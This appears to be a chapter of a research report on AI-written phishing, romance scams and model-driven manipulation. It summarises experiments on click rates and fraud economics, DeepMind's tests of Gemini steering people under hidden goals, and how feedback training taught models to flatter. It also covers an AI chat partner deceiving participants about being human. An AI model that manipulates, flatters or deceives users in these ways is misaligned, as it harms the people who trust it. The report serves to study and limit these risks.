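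The French company Mistral put the weights of its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model on Hugging Face, a public download site, in late October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). It had planned about three weeks of testing with developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities before the release (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model*). This kind of testing matters more for an open model because the developer can't fix a fault in every copy after release.

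Amazon (2026) released Ergo on December 1. It scored 65.4% on Amazon's own software tasks, above the closed GPT-5.5 (55.3%) but well below Claude Opus 5.5 (85.3%). That gap probably matters little for writing a single phishing email, which much older models could already do, but it may matter more for an agent that has to run a long scam by itself.

A model's size partly limits who can run it. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). At one byte per parameter, it would need about 1.1 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. But fraud does not require the largest models, and researchers have used local models in a phishing experiment with 7,700 people.

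None of this shows which models fraudsters actually use. A criminal who already gets usable messages from a hosted chatbot has little reason to set up a private model, and not everyone who did so would need to tamper with its refusals. DeepSeek-Chat v3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick, for example, have open weights and often complied with some kinds of scam request in Heiding and Lermen's test.

Open release also has substantial benefits. Amazon reports that customers want to run models on their own hardware and adapt them to their own data. Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, describes a pitch to businesses worried about losing access to closed AI. A bank could use an open model to look for scams in customers' conversations without sending those conversations to an outside company. Safety research benefits too. The experiments on fine-tuning and internal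 activity described above all required direct access to the parameters, so they used open-weight models.

Open models limit what any hosted safeguard can achieve. Suppose a hosted service blocks 90 of 100 fraudsters, and two thirds of those it blocks switch to an open model that serves them equally well. The safeguard then stops only 30 people. Blocking 99 would stop just three more, but if only a third switched, blocking 90 would stop 60. A service that already blocks 90 therefore gains more from whatever makes switching difficult, such as the cost of hardware or the skill needed to run a model, than from perfecting its refusals.

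## What AI-written fraud does to people in experiments

A fraudster who gets past a safeguard gains only the difference between what he can do with the model and what he could have done without it. If he writes to N people, his gain is roughly

V = N · v · (p₁ − p₀) − c

The symbols mean the following:

- p₁ is the share of recipients who click when the model writes the message.
- p₀ is the share who click on whatever he would have sent otherwise.
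- v is the average value of a click to him.
- c is the extra cost of using the model.

Several teams have estimated p₁ by sending real people harmless imitations of phishing messages. Fewer have a good comparison for p₀, and estimates of v are mostly guesswork.

### Personalised email to a university's staff

The most informative of these experiments targeted 7,741 employees at a German university. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues presented it at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026, in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*. They searched the web for each email address and found public information on 4,010 of the employees. For 3,310 of these people, open-weight models running on the researchers' own hardware summarised the search results and wrote an email based on them, often about a conference or a possible collaboration. A senior researcher wrote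 personal emails to another 100, chosen at random, spending five minutes on research and two on writing for each. Everyone else got a generic email, either a password notice adapted from the university's earlier training exercises or a survey invitation written by GPT-4o.

The published click rates are 3.9% for generic emails, 10.0% for the models' personal emails and 24.2% for the researcher's. The table applies each rate to the same 3,310 recipients.

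| Type of email | Click rate | Clicks among 3,310 people | Time to prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 3.9% | 129 | one template |
| Personalised by models | 10.0% | 330 | about 42 hours on one chip |
| Personalised by a person | 24.2% | 801 | about 386 hours of work |

Czybik and colleagues say that personalisation by models almost triples the click rate, but this overstates the effect. Most of the generic emails went to staff with no public profile, who were less likely to click. Among staff who did have a profile, 32 of the 600 sent a generic email clicked, or 5.3%. At that rate, generic emails to 3,310 people would have produced 177 clicks, and the models' personalised emails produced a little less than twice as many. The difference is still too large to be plausibly due to chance.

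The click rate for human-written emails is less certain because it is based on 24 clicks on 99 delivered emails, all written by one expert. The 95% confidence interval is about 17% to 34%, and even the low end is well above the models' rate.

The setting probably lowered all the rates. The university regularly trains its staff to spot phishing, and a week before the emails began it told them to expect an exercise and to delete anything suspicious. On the other hand, the university let the emails bypass its spam filter, which a real attacker could not arrange. This may not have mattered much, because the filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails when the researchers tested it on them.

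Czybik and colleagues put the cost of personalisation at 3 cents per email, but they also say that reaching all 3,310 people takes a budget of $150, or 4.5 cents each. Their detailed accounts support the lower figure. They spent $20 on searches and estimated about $100 for 50 hours of computing to produce 4,010 emails, or 3 cents each. At that price, 3,310 emails cost $99, or 30 cents per click, compared with 45 cents if the $150 budget is right. Neither figure includes the labour of building the system.

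### Personal details have to fit

More information about a person did not make the models' emails more effective. Staff with short and medium-length profiles clicked 12.7% and 12.1% of the time, compared with only 6.3% for those with the longest profiles. Czybik and colleagues compared the profiles with the emails and found that the models paraphrased more when they had more material, so the emails contained fewer concrete facts. This may explain the lower click rate, but people with a large public presence could also be warier or receive more unsolicited invitations. The researchers did not assign profile lengths at random, so the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

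*Engineered Persuasion*, a September 2026 survey by Francia, Hansen and colleagues, looked more closely at how readers react to such details. The researchers asked 180 American workers about their jobs and had GPT-4o use the answers to write eight phishing emails for each of them. The least personal emails mentioned only the recipient's employer. The most personal could also use the recipient's name, job title and duties, a coworker's name and a project they shared. Participants knew that every email was simulated phishing. They rated how convincing each one was and said what they would do with it.

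The share of participants who said they would open the link rose from 31.9% for the least personal emails to 43.0% for the most personal. The two levels in between were both at about 36%, and neither differed clearly from the lowest. Participants also explained why their highest- and lowest-rated emails did or did not convince them. In two thirds of the 329 comments about personal detail, they said it helped. In the rest, they said it hurt, usually because it was wrong or vague. One email, for example, asked for lesson plans from somebody who doesn't write any. Of the 62 comments about the means of communication, 58 were negative, for instance because the request would normally have come by phone or through the company's chat program.

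Personal detail may also make a campaign harder to discover. Among participants who did not want to open the link, the share who said they would report the email fell from 37% to 28% as the emails became more personal, while more said they would just delete it. If employees behave this way at work, a security team would hear about a personalised campaign later than about a crude one.

These percentages are stated intentions, so they are poor estimates of real clicks. Overall, participants chose to open the link 36.9% of the time, although they knew the emails were phishing. That is more than three times the click rate for the models' personal emails at the German university, where the deception was real. The comparison between levels of detail is more useful because the same people judged all four levels. Francia and colleagues included no human-written emails, so their survey cannot show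 whether a person would have chosen better details than GPT-4o did.

### Can a model match a skilled writer?

The German experiment suggests that models are clearly worse than a skilled human writer. A smaller American one found no difference. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, in *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing*, a 2024 preprint that appeared in a journal in June 2026, recruited 101 people through flyers and mailing lists at universities. They divided them at random into four groups:

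- **Control:** an ordinary spam email, toned down until email providers accepted it. 12% clicked.
- **Human experts:** an email by the researchers that followed published advice on persuasion. 54% clicked.
- **Full automation:** emails from a system that researched each person online and then wrote to them using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. 54% clicked.
- **Automation with human help:** emails from the same system after the researchers had checked and sometimes corrected its work. 56% clicked.

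The most important difference between the two experiments is how hard the human writers tried. The researcher in Germany wrote a separate email for each of 100 people. The American experts sent their whole group a single email, about a research project broad enough to interest almost anyone at a university. Their tie with the automated system was therefore between a mass email and individual ones. When Heiding and colleagues prepared individual emails by hand, for four people, each one took about 34 minutes. The German researcher beat the models with only seven minutes of work, but nobody has tested how well 34 minutes of human work would do against either system.

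The American groups were also very small. The two rates of 54% represent 13 of 24 people for the experts and 14 of 26 for full automation, so the true rates could easily differ by 25 percentage points in either direction. A formatting mistake may have been enough to raise the experts' rate. In 11 of the 24 expert emails, the link accidentally covered a large block of text. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the other 13. This difference could be chance, but if everyone had clicked at the lower rate, the experts' rate would have been 38%, and full automation would have appeared more effective.

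Recruitment helps explain why rates were so much higher at the American universities. Participants there had volunteered, told the researchers what they worked on, and agreed to receive what the researchers described as targeted marketing emails. The German staff had not volunteered and had just received a warning about phishing. Recruitment does less to explain the gap between human-written and model-written emails, because within each experiment the recipients of both came from the same pool.

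The studies also used different models. Czybik and colleagues chose open models small enough for an attacker to run privately, the largest with 14 billion parameters. In an informal trial, ChatGPT produced better profiles of people than these models had. The American system used leading commercial models. The researchers judged that it had found accurate and sufficient information on 88% of its targets and had identified the wrong person in 4% of cases. About 40% of the people who received its emails gave the personal content as a reason for trusting them, compared with about 20% of those who received the experts' email.

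Two other experiments only partly agree with these findings. In *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*, Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024) sent the workforce of a large American university, about 9,000 people, emails that appeared to come from inside the organisation. Emails written by language models worked as well as those by communications professionals, and better when they exploited current events. The emails were templates for many recipients, so the experiment tested writing but not research on individuals. In an earlier experiment by Heiding and others, which Czybik and colleagues summarise, people did better than GPT-4. GPT-4's emails had click rates of up to 44%, and those by humans using psychological techniques up to 79%, but the experiment had only 112 participants.

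A model can probably write a general workplace message as well as a professional, but the small open models tested in Germany were worse than an expert at deciding what would interest a particular stranger. Models may improve at this. Heiding and colleagues judged that 71% of their own system's emails needed no changes, compared with 25% of emails a model had written a year earlier, although they were grading their own work. The models in all these experiments date from 2025 or earlier.

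### A week of conversation

Email experiments measure the effect of one message, but romance-baiting takes weeks of messages, and a model used for it competes with people who run these scams full time.

Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders of romance-baiting operations in Southeast Asia between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them trafficking survivors, and the others included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers also reconstructed the staffing of one division of about 300 people in Myanmar. In that division, 87% of the staff found victims and built up their trust, working from scripts and under quotas. The other 13% were managers and specialists, who took over to extract money.

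From late 2024 the researchers also asked about AI. All 34 insiders interviewed in that period said their operations used ChatGPT every day. Workers used it to improve the tone of drafts, translate messages into languages they did not speak, and suggest replies based on the chat so far. A few operations were experimenting with letting one worker handle several victims at once. Nobody described a scam that AI ran from beginning to end, mainly, insiders said, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for a model by the message. The researchers found their interviewees through charities, survivor networks and personal contacts, so 34 out of 34 does not show how common daily use is across the industry.

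Gressel and colleagues then tested whether a model could build trust on its own. Participants chatted by text with two partners for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each, in what they thought was a study of how people form relationships online. They believed both partners were human, but one was a program built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It had a memory of earlier days, and used delays and typing errors to seem human. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app, which stood in for the fake investment platform in a real scam.

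Of the 22 participants who finished, 46% complied with the model's request and 18% with the human's. They also gave the model higher trust scores, and most sent it well over half of their messages. Several praised it as a good listener. One participant became suspicious and asked whether it was using AI, but accepted its explanation that it was typing between work projects. When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly guessed which one, so there were signs that people could recognize once they knew to look.

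The result is striking, but the comparison has several weaknesses:

- **The human partners were beginners.** They had six hours of training and did the chatting as part of their ordinary jobs. Real scammers have months of practice, and their bosses may threaten them with violence if they miss a quota.
- **The requests differed.** The model recommended a productivity app, which it had begun to mention two days earlier, and the human recommended a puzzle game. Some people may just have preferred the first app.
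- **The setting encouraged trust.** Both partners introduced themselves as members of the study team, and the participants had agreed to talk to them every day. A real scammer has to get a stranger to reply at all.
- **Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out.** They gave reasons unrelated to the study, but those who stayed may have been the ones who enjoyed the chats most.

The sample is also small enough for chance to matter. The percentages correspond to about ten people who installed the model's app and four who installed the human's. Everyone had both partners, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many people installed both apps. Two equally persuasive partners would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time if all four also installed the model's app, and about 18% of the time if none of them did. The trial shows that a model can keep up a false identity for a week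 and get some people to act on its advice, but it is weak evidence that models would do better than professional scammers.

### From a click to lost money

Getting someone to click a link, promise to click one or install an app is easier than getting their savings. Heiding and Lermen, whose test of refusals appeared earlier, also sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers in California. Twelve of them, or 11%, clicked on at least one email. The researchers call these people compromised, although they had only opened a link to a page explaining the study. One of them, an 85-year-old retired doctor, told the researchers that he had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank had stopped the payment.

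The 11% rate comes from 108 people, so the true rate could be between about 6% and 18%. The volunteers knew they were in a study about email, and some got three messages within a few days, which may have made them careful. Emails from Meta's model drew eight of the 12 clicks, while 73 emails from DeepSeek and GPT models drew none. But the emails also used different templates, so these results do not fairly compare how dangerous the models are. More importantly, nobody received a human-written phishing email, so the study cannot show whether AI made these people more vulnerable.

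To get from clicks to money, Heiding and colleagues multiply two assumed quantities:

v = m · q

Here m is the average amount a successful attack brings in, and q is the share of clicks that lead to a payment. They set m at $136, based on industry estimates. They found no reliable figure for q in phishing, so they used the rates at which visitors to legitimate online shops become customers. The median is 2.35%, and rates by industry range from 0.6% to 7.9%.

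These assumptions let us estimate what the German university's staff would have been worth to a fraudster. The baseline is a generic email, assumed to cost nothing and get 177 clicks from the 3,310 people with profiles. Compared with this baseline, the models' emails bring 153 more clicks and cost $99, while human-written emails bring 624 more and take 386 hours. That time costs $869 at the global average wage of $2.25 an hour that Heiding and colleagues use.

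| Share of clicks that pay (q) | Value of a click (v) | Gain from model-written emails | Gain from human-written emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | $0.82 | $26 | −$360 |
| 2.35% | $3.20 | $390 | $1,125 |
| 7.9% | $10.74 | $1,545 | $5,835 |

In the lower two rows, the fraudster earns more with low-paid human writers than with the models, because the list of victims is fixed and a person gets more money from it. This is consistent with what insiders told Gressel and colleagues about trafficked workers, though it assumes that a fraudster can hire a skilled writer for $2.25 an hour. At the average American wage of $34.55, human-written emails lose money in every row.

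The models do better when there are many potential victims. In the 386 hours a person needs to write 3,310 emails, one chip could write about 31,000. At a 10% click rate, those emails would get around 3,100 clicks, nearly four times the human's total, for about $930. Automation is therefore most useful to fraudsters who can email an almost unlimited number of addresses, and less useful to those who want to get into one particular organisation.

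Heiding and colleagues reach a more dramatic conclusion, estimating a profit of $98 an hour for full automation and $1.20 for human experts at the median value of q and the global average wage. But they assume the experts spend 30 minutes on every recipient, although the email that achieved 54% was a single text sent to 24 people. Spreading the 30 minutes over all 24 raises the experts' profit to about $80 an hour. The researchers reasonably point out that one email would not suit a larger and more mixed audience.

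Their break-even point also depends heavily on the click rate. They estimate that building an automated system costs $16,120 in labour, which a fraudster would recover after writing to 9,878 people if 54% of them clicked. At the 10% click rate from Germany, with their other assumptions unchanged, the fraudster would have to write to about 69,000 people.

m and q are the weakest part of all these calculations. Bethany and colleagues cite an earlier study of real phishing campaigns in which at least 7.42% of visitors gave up their login details and later suffered fraudulent transactions, which would put q close to the top of the range. The $136 may be far too low for some victims. According to FBI figures that Heiding and Lermen quote, about 147,000 Americans aged 60 and over reported losing nearly $4.9 billion to online fraud in 2024, or about $33,000 each on average. That average covers every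 kind of online fraud, and people who lose small amounts often don't report them. Still, if a romance-baiting victim loses tens of thousands of dollars, the price of a model hardly matters.

### The harm a safeguard prevents

In these calculations the fraudster's only alternative was a generic email. A real fraudster whom one model refuses can also try another model, download an open one, hire someone or write the message himself. No experiment described here measures what happens after a refusal, so none can show how much harm a safeguard prevents.

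The German experiment comes closest to an answer for one kind of attack. Czybik and colleagues ran the models that wrote 3,310 of the personalised emails on their own hardware, so no company's filters or account bans applied. They did use GPT-4o, a hosted model, to create training examples for the model that wrote the emails. But once an attacker has such a system, p₀ is already 10%. A hosted model that produces equally good emails adds nothing, and V is zero or negative however badly its safeguards fail. A hosted model that could match the human expert's 24% would be more useful to the attacker, so safeguards that kept him from using it would matter more.

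In romance-baiting, the alternative to a language model is a trafficked worker. If ChatGPT refused every message from a scam compound, the workers would presumably go back to the scripts and ordinary translation software they used a few years ago. They might reach fewer victims in Arabic or Portuguese and write less convincingly. Gressel and colleagues compared a model working alone with a person working alone, but insiders described people working with a model's help. Nobody has measured how many more victims that help brings in.

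Measuring it would require a different experiment, in which researchers hire people to play the fraudster. They could give some a fully safeguarded model, some an unrestricted one and some no model, let each group use whatever else it could find, and count how many consenting recipients each group deceived and how long it took. This would estimate p₁ and p₀ directly, for ordinary people as well as experts. The experiment could not measure lost money, since no ethics board would let researchers take it. For that, an AI company would have to work with banks or the police to compare reported losses before and after it tightened a safeguard, though fraudsters would also be changing their methods for other reasons.

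## Persuasion and manipulation by the model itself

A model can also manipulate the person it is talking to, with no fraudster involved. A company might tell its savings chatbot to favour one fund without telling customers, or a model might have learned in training that people like answers that agree with them. Refusal training does not prevent this because the user's question is harmless.

Testers measure this danger in two ways. Propensity is how often a model uses manipulative tactics, such as inventing a deadline. Efficacy is how much people change their beliefs or behaviour after talking to the model. The seven-day trust experiment described earlier measured only efficacy.

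### Google DeepMind's experiments

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, measured both for Gemini 3 Pro, a model made by their own company, Google DeepMind. They ran nine experiments with 10,101 participants, covering public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India.

Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments they rated their support for a proposal, in finance they split a hypothetical sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and in health they chose between two food supplements. The researchers then randomly assigned them to three groups of similar size. The first group talked to a Gemini model that had a hidden goal, such as promoting the risky fund, and instructions to use particular manipulative cues. The second talked to a Gemini model that also had a hidden goal, but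 with instructions not to deceive anyone or invent facts instead of instructions to use the cues. The third read information cards, which also favoured one side.

Afterwards participants gave their opinion again. They could also act on it by signing a petition, asking to see an adviser, or putting some of their bonus payment towards a donation, an investment or a supplement trial. The researchers explained at the end that the funds, supplements and charities were all fictitious.

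To measure propensity, the researchers looked for eight cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning an out-group
- sowing doubt about the people and institutions around the user
- sowing doubt about the user's own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

A language model judge checked every response in the policy experiments for manipulative cues. It found at least one in 30.3% of responses when Gemini was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when Gemini was given only the hidden goal. These rates are rough, because the judge was about 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate on a set made up largely of hard cases. The difference between the two rates is more reliable, because the same judge scored both conditions.

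The next table gives the efficacy results. "Switched sides" covers people who began on the opposite side from the model or cards. "Grew more certain" covers people who began neutral or on the same side, who are counted if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale.

| Outcome | Cards | Hidden goal only | Told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
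| Policy: grew more certain | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: gave money | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: switched sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: grew more certain | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: invested bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: switched sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: grew more certain | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Akbulut and colleagues report these results as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who did not. In finance, 327 people switched sides after talking to the model with instructions to manipulate and 175 did not, compared with 153 and 282 in the card group, so the odds ratio is

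(327 / 175) / (153 / 282) = 3.44

An odds ratio of 1 would mean that the model did no better than the cards. The share of people who switched rose from 35% to 65%, so they were 1.85 times as likely to switch, even though the odds ratio is 3.44.

In the policy experiments, the instruction to manipulate more than tripled the share of responses containing manipulative cues but made little difference to what people believed. The odds ratios for switching sides were 2.10 with the instruction and 1.83 without it. The corresponding shares differ by 3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −3 to +9, so the cues may have had a modest effect that the experiment was too small to detect. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief and may have backfired, while maligning others and sowing doubt about the user's surroundings were associated with more. These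 are only correlations, and a model may well appeal to fear because the person is already resisting.

The effects were largest in finance. People who talked to either version of Gemini were far more likely to change their allocation than people who read cards, and more of them risked their own bonus on it. The instruction to manipulate made people certain more often (49% against 42%) but did not clearly make them switch more often. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a conversation may simply have helped people engage with the technical details.

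In health, the model with only a hidden goal was less likely than the cards to make people more certain, with an odds ratio of 0.73 (95% confidence interval 0.58 to 0.93). The cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because they took the form of reviews from a focus group. Participants also found Gemini less knowledgeable and more repetitive on health than on the other subjects, possibly because of its built-in caution about medical topics. Instructing the model to manipulate raised the share who switched sides from 41% to 55%, so the finding on policy that extra manipulation adds little does not hold for every subject.

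Indian participants' results differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons, so test results from one country are a poor guide to results in another.

The experiments had no group that talked to a model arguing openly for its side, so we cannot tell how much of the effect came from manipulation and how much from ordinary argument in a conversation. Counting cues does not separate the two either. More than nine in ten responses from the model with only a hidden goal contained none of the eight cues, but readers did not know that the model had an agenda.

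### Persuasion by volume of facts

Political experiments suggest how a model can persuade people without many such cues. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, collected 76,977 responses from UK adults who had discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group, while models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points. Tailoring the argument to the individual added only 0.4 points on average.

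Earlier findings on tailoring are mixed. Matz and colleagues found in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024) that people rated messages as more persuasive if the messages matched their political ideology. But such ratings are weaker evidence than a change of opinion. Argyle, Busby and colleagues found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025) that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

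In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, only 62% of the claims made by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate when it was told to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." Telling a Llama model to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive, so the false claims seem to have been a by-product of making more claims.

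Lin and colleagues reached similar conclusions about elections in *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025). They had models argue for leading candidates in the US, Canada and Poland, which shifted voters' preferences more than video advertisements typically do. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release about the study, facts and evidence worked better than discussing the candidates' personalities. In all three countries, models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, although the researchers had told them to stick to facts. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the effects did not depend on hiding its purpose.

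The explanation based on facts does not fit every model. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people using the same fact-heavy instructions as Hackenburg and colleagues. The instructions gave no overall advantage across the models. GPT-5 raised the share of people on its side by 20 percentage points with a plain instruction to persuade, but by only 11 with the fact-heavy instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better with the fact-heavy instructions, rising from 17 points to 20. Conversations with more sources and numbers did not change minds more, but those that urged the person to take a specific action did. These last results are correlations, and a model may urge action only when a person is already starting to agree.

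*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of how volume affects persuasion. Models moved opinions by about 14 points, compared with 8 for elite competitive debaters who had researched the issues and could win cash bonuses. The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held a model to roughly human length and speed, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The limit removed about 4 of the 14 points, and the model did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

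Whether persuasion by volume counts as manipulation depends on why it works. A reader may use their judgement and find one argument in a long list convincing, or may take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong without weighing any of the claims. The 2026 data fit both explanations. They also show that readers were poor at spotting errors. The share of a speaker's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with the reader's sense that the speaker had lied or made things up.

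The models' influence on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months later. That is reassuring about elections a year away but less so about money, since someone who pays during the conversation does not get the money back when the belief fades. In another part of the study, people could donate some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for a conversation with a professional fundraiser.

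### Whether models refuse to persuade

A model trained to refuse harmful requests can refuse when an operator openly tells it to persuade people of something harmful. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader*, built a test called PersuSafety with 472 unethical persuasion tasks, including financial scams, and 100 neutral ones. They asked eight models from 2023 and 2024 to persuade a simulated person, played by GPT-4o, over up to 15 turns. Human annotators recorded refusals, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the other conversations for 15 unethical tactics, on a scale from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present).

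Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most of the unethical tasks, while Mistral 7B accepted most of them, but Claude used unethical tactics heavily in the tasks it did accept. The comparison is not entirely fair because each model's score covers only the tasks it accepted, and Claude graded its own conversations. The neutral tasks are more informative about the harm an ordinary business might do. In those tasks, Claude's score for manipulative emotional appeals rose from 1.29 to 1.77 when the researchers told it about the other person's emotional weaknesses. A customer database could give a sales chatbot the same kind of information. However, GPT-4o played the person being persuaded, and real customers may react differently. Newer models may also behave differently.

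Researchers led by the nonprofit FAR.AI have tested newer models on extreme subjects such as terrorism. Their first paper, *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025), introduced a test of whether a model attempts to persuade, regardless of whether it succeeds. Models that almost always refused to help with a crime often agreed to persuade someone else to commit it. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted persuasion on clearly harmful subjects less than 10% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro attempted it almost every time, compared with 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro still did so 75% of the time when the researchers removed two sentences from the instructions, and about 25% of the time when it reasoned more before each answer.

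These results predate the companies' current models, and the rates for successive Gemini versions went up and down with no clear trend. But they show that a developer can train a model to refuse nearly all such requests, though the same training may do little about milder ones. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused to promote conspiracy theories or the undermining of human control only 15% to 20% of the time. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, every model argued its assigned side on the minimum wage and immigration, as expected for lawful political opinions. A hidden instruction to favour one investment fund looks much more like these milder requests than like terrorist recruitment.

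### How approval teaches flattery

A model can also learn to manipulate without an operator asking it to. Training on human feedback rewards the answers people prefer, and people often prefer to hear that they are right.

A small preference is enough. Suppose a user describes a weak business plan, and raters choose a flattering answer over a candid one 55% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula given earlier, the flattering answer's reward is higher by log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. If the starting model gives each answer half the time and the drift penalty β is 0.1, the best policy under the training objective gives the flattering answer with probability

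σ(0.20 / 0.1) ≈ 88%

Raters who were nearly indifferent have produced a model that flatters almost nine times in ten.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model had become excessively flattering and agreeable. The company partly blamed a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the main reward signal that kept flattery in check. Routine tests before release and trials with a small group of users had produced good results. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery to weigh against those results.

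Later that year Cheng and colleagues at Stanford University reported that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. After talking to a flattering model, participants in their experiments became more convinced that they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair it. They also rated the flattering model's answers as better and trusted it more, so a developer who relied on those ratings would have chosen the more harmful model.

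User approval is probably an equally poor guide to truth. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people felt they had learned a lot both from conversations with many true claims and from those with many false ones. Ratings given at the end of a chat would therefore reward both kinds of conversation.

### What is worth keeping

A model that gives people true reasons does not bypass their judgement, any more than a person who does so. Training models not to persuade at all would therefore remove much that is useful. Kowal and colleagues give the example of helping people quit smoking, and a patient who asks a chatbot whether to finish a course of antibiotics needs a firm answer with reasons. Hackenburg and colleagues add that cheap persuasion could help small charities and grassroots campaigns compete with richer rivals, and that people might come away better informed.

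The benefit depends on the reasons being true, and readers cannot be relied on to check them. It also depends on who chose the goal. A smoker who asks for encouragement to quit has chosen it, unlike a saver whose adviser secretly works for a fund manager. A developer could therefore let the model persuade people but require it to be accurate and to disclose whose interests it serves. Lin and colleagues' chatbots changed minds even though people knew what the chatbots were for, so these requirements would barely weaken honest persuasion, but disclosure alone would not protect people much.

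### Rules, training and tests

Developers have written rules against manipulation. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, models should not flatter users or steer them towards a hidden agenda. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should influence beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument. Written rules give a standard for judging a model's behaviour, but they don't ensure that the model meets it. In the DeepMind study, Gemini used manipulative cues in 8.8% of responses despite an instruction in its prompt not to deceive. Training a model on a rule may work better than putting the rule in a prompt.

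López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering factual questions about politics. Refusals of manipulative requests rose from 9% to 85%, but refusals on XSTest, the set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, rose from 2% to 74%. In another comparison, the researchers added matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests on the same subject to the training data. On new pairs, this reduced refusals of the harmless request from 33% to 4%, while refusals of the harmful one fell only from 92% to 88%. Matched pairs thus prevented most mistaken refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, at least for a small model and requests that state their purpose.

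This kind of training affects which requests a model accepts, not how it talks to people once it has accepted one. For that, a developer could penalise manipulative cues directly:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ · c(y)

Here r is the usual reward, c(y) is 1 if a judge finds a cue in the answer and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The model would learn to avoid whatever the judge detects, and DeepMind's judge was unreliable on hard cases. Removing the cues might also do less good than it seems to, because if fear and guilt put people off, a model that stopped using them would be more pleasant to talk to and perhaps more persuasive. Penalising false claims looks more promising, since fabrication did not help the Llama model persuade people.

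A developer could also make replies shorter and slower without having to judge their content. In the debating experiment, this reduced a model's effect on opinions by about 30%. Few people would accept a 92-second wait for every answer, but a limit on length alone might be tolerable in a chatbot that sells financial products.

Tests before release can catch a bad version if they are large enough. In its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google found that the model manipulated more often than earlier models but found no evidence that it did so more effectively. Kowal and colleagues point out that the average odds of a change in belief had roughly doubled from Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the margins of error were too wide to show whether the newer model was more effective. A test needs about 1,500 people per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 35% to 40% in the share of people who switch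 sides. A propensity test, which measures how often a model manipulates, needs no participants and can run on every new version, so it is a sensible first check. In DeepMind's policy experiments, however, it would have made the two versions of Gemini look very different when their effects on people were similar.

### Company frameworks and European law

The leading companies disagree about whether manipulation belongs among the severe risks they formally test for. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, saying it would address it through the Model Spec, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Persuasion is still not among the capabilities it tracked for GPT-6.2. Google added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set thresholds for weapons and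 AI research but none for persuasion.

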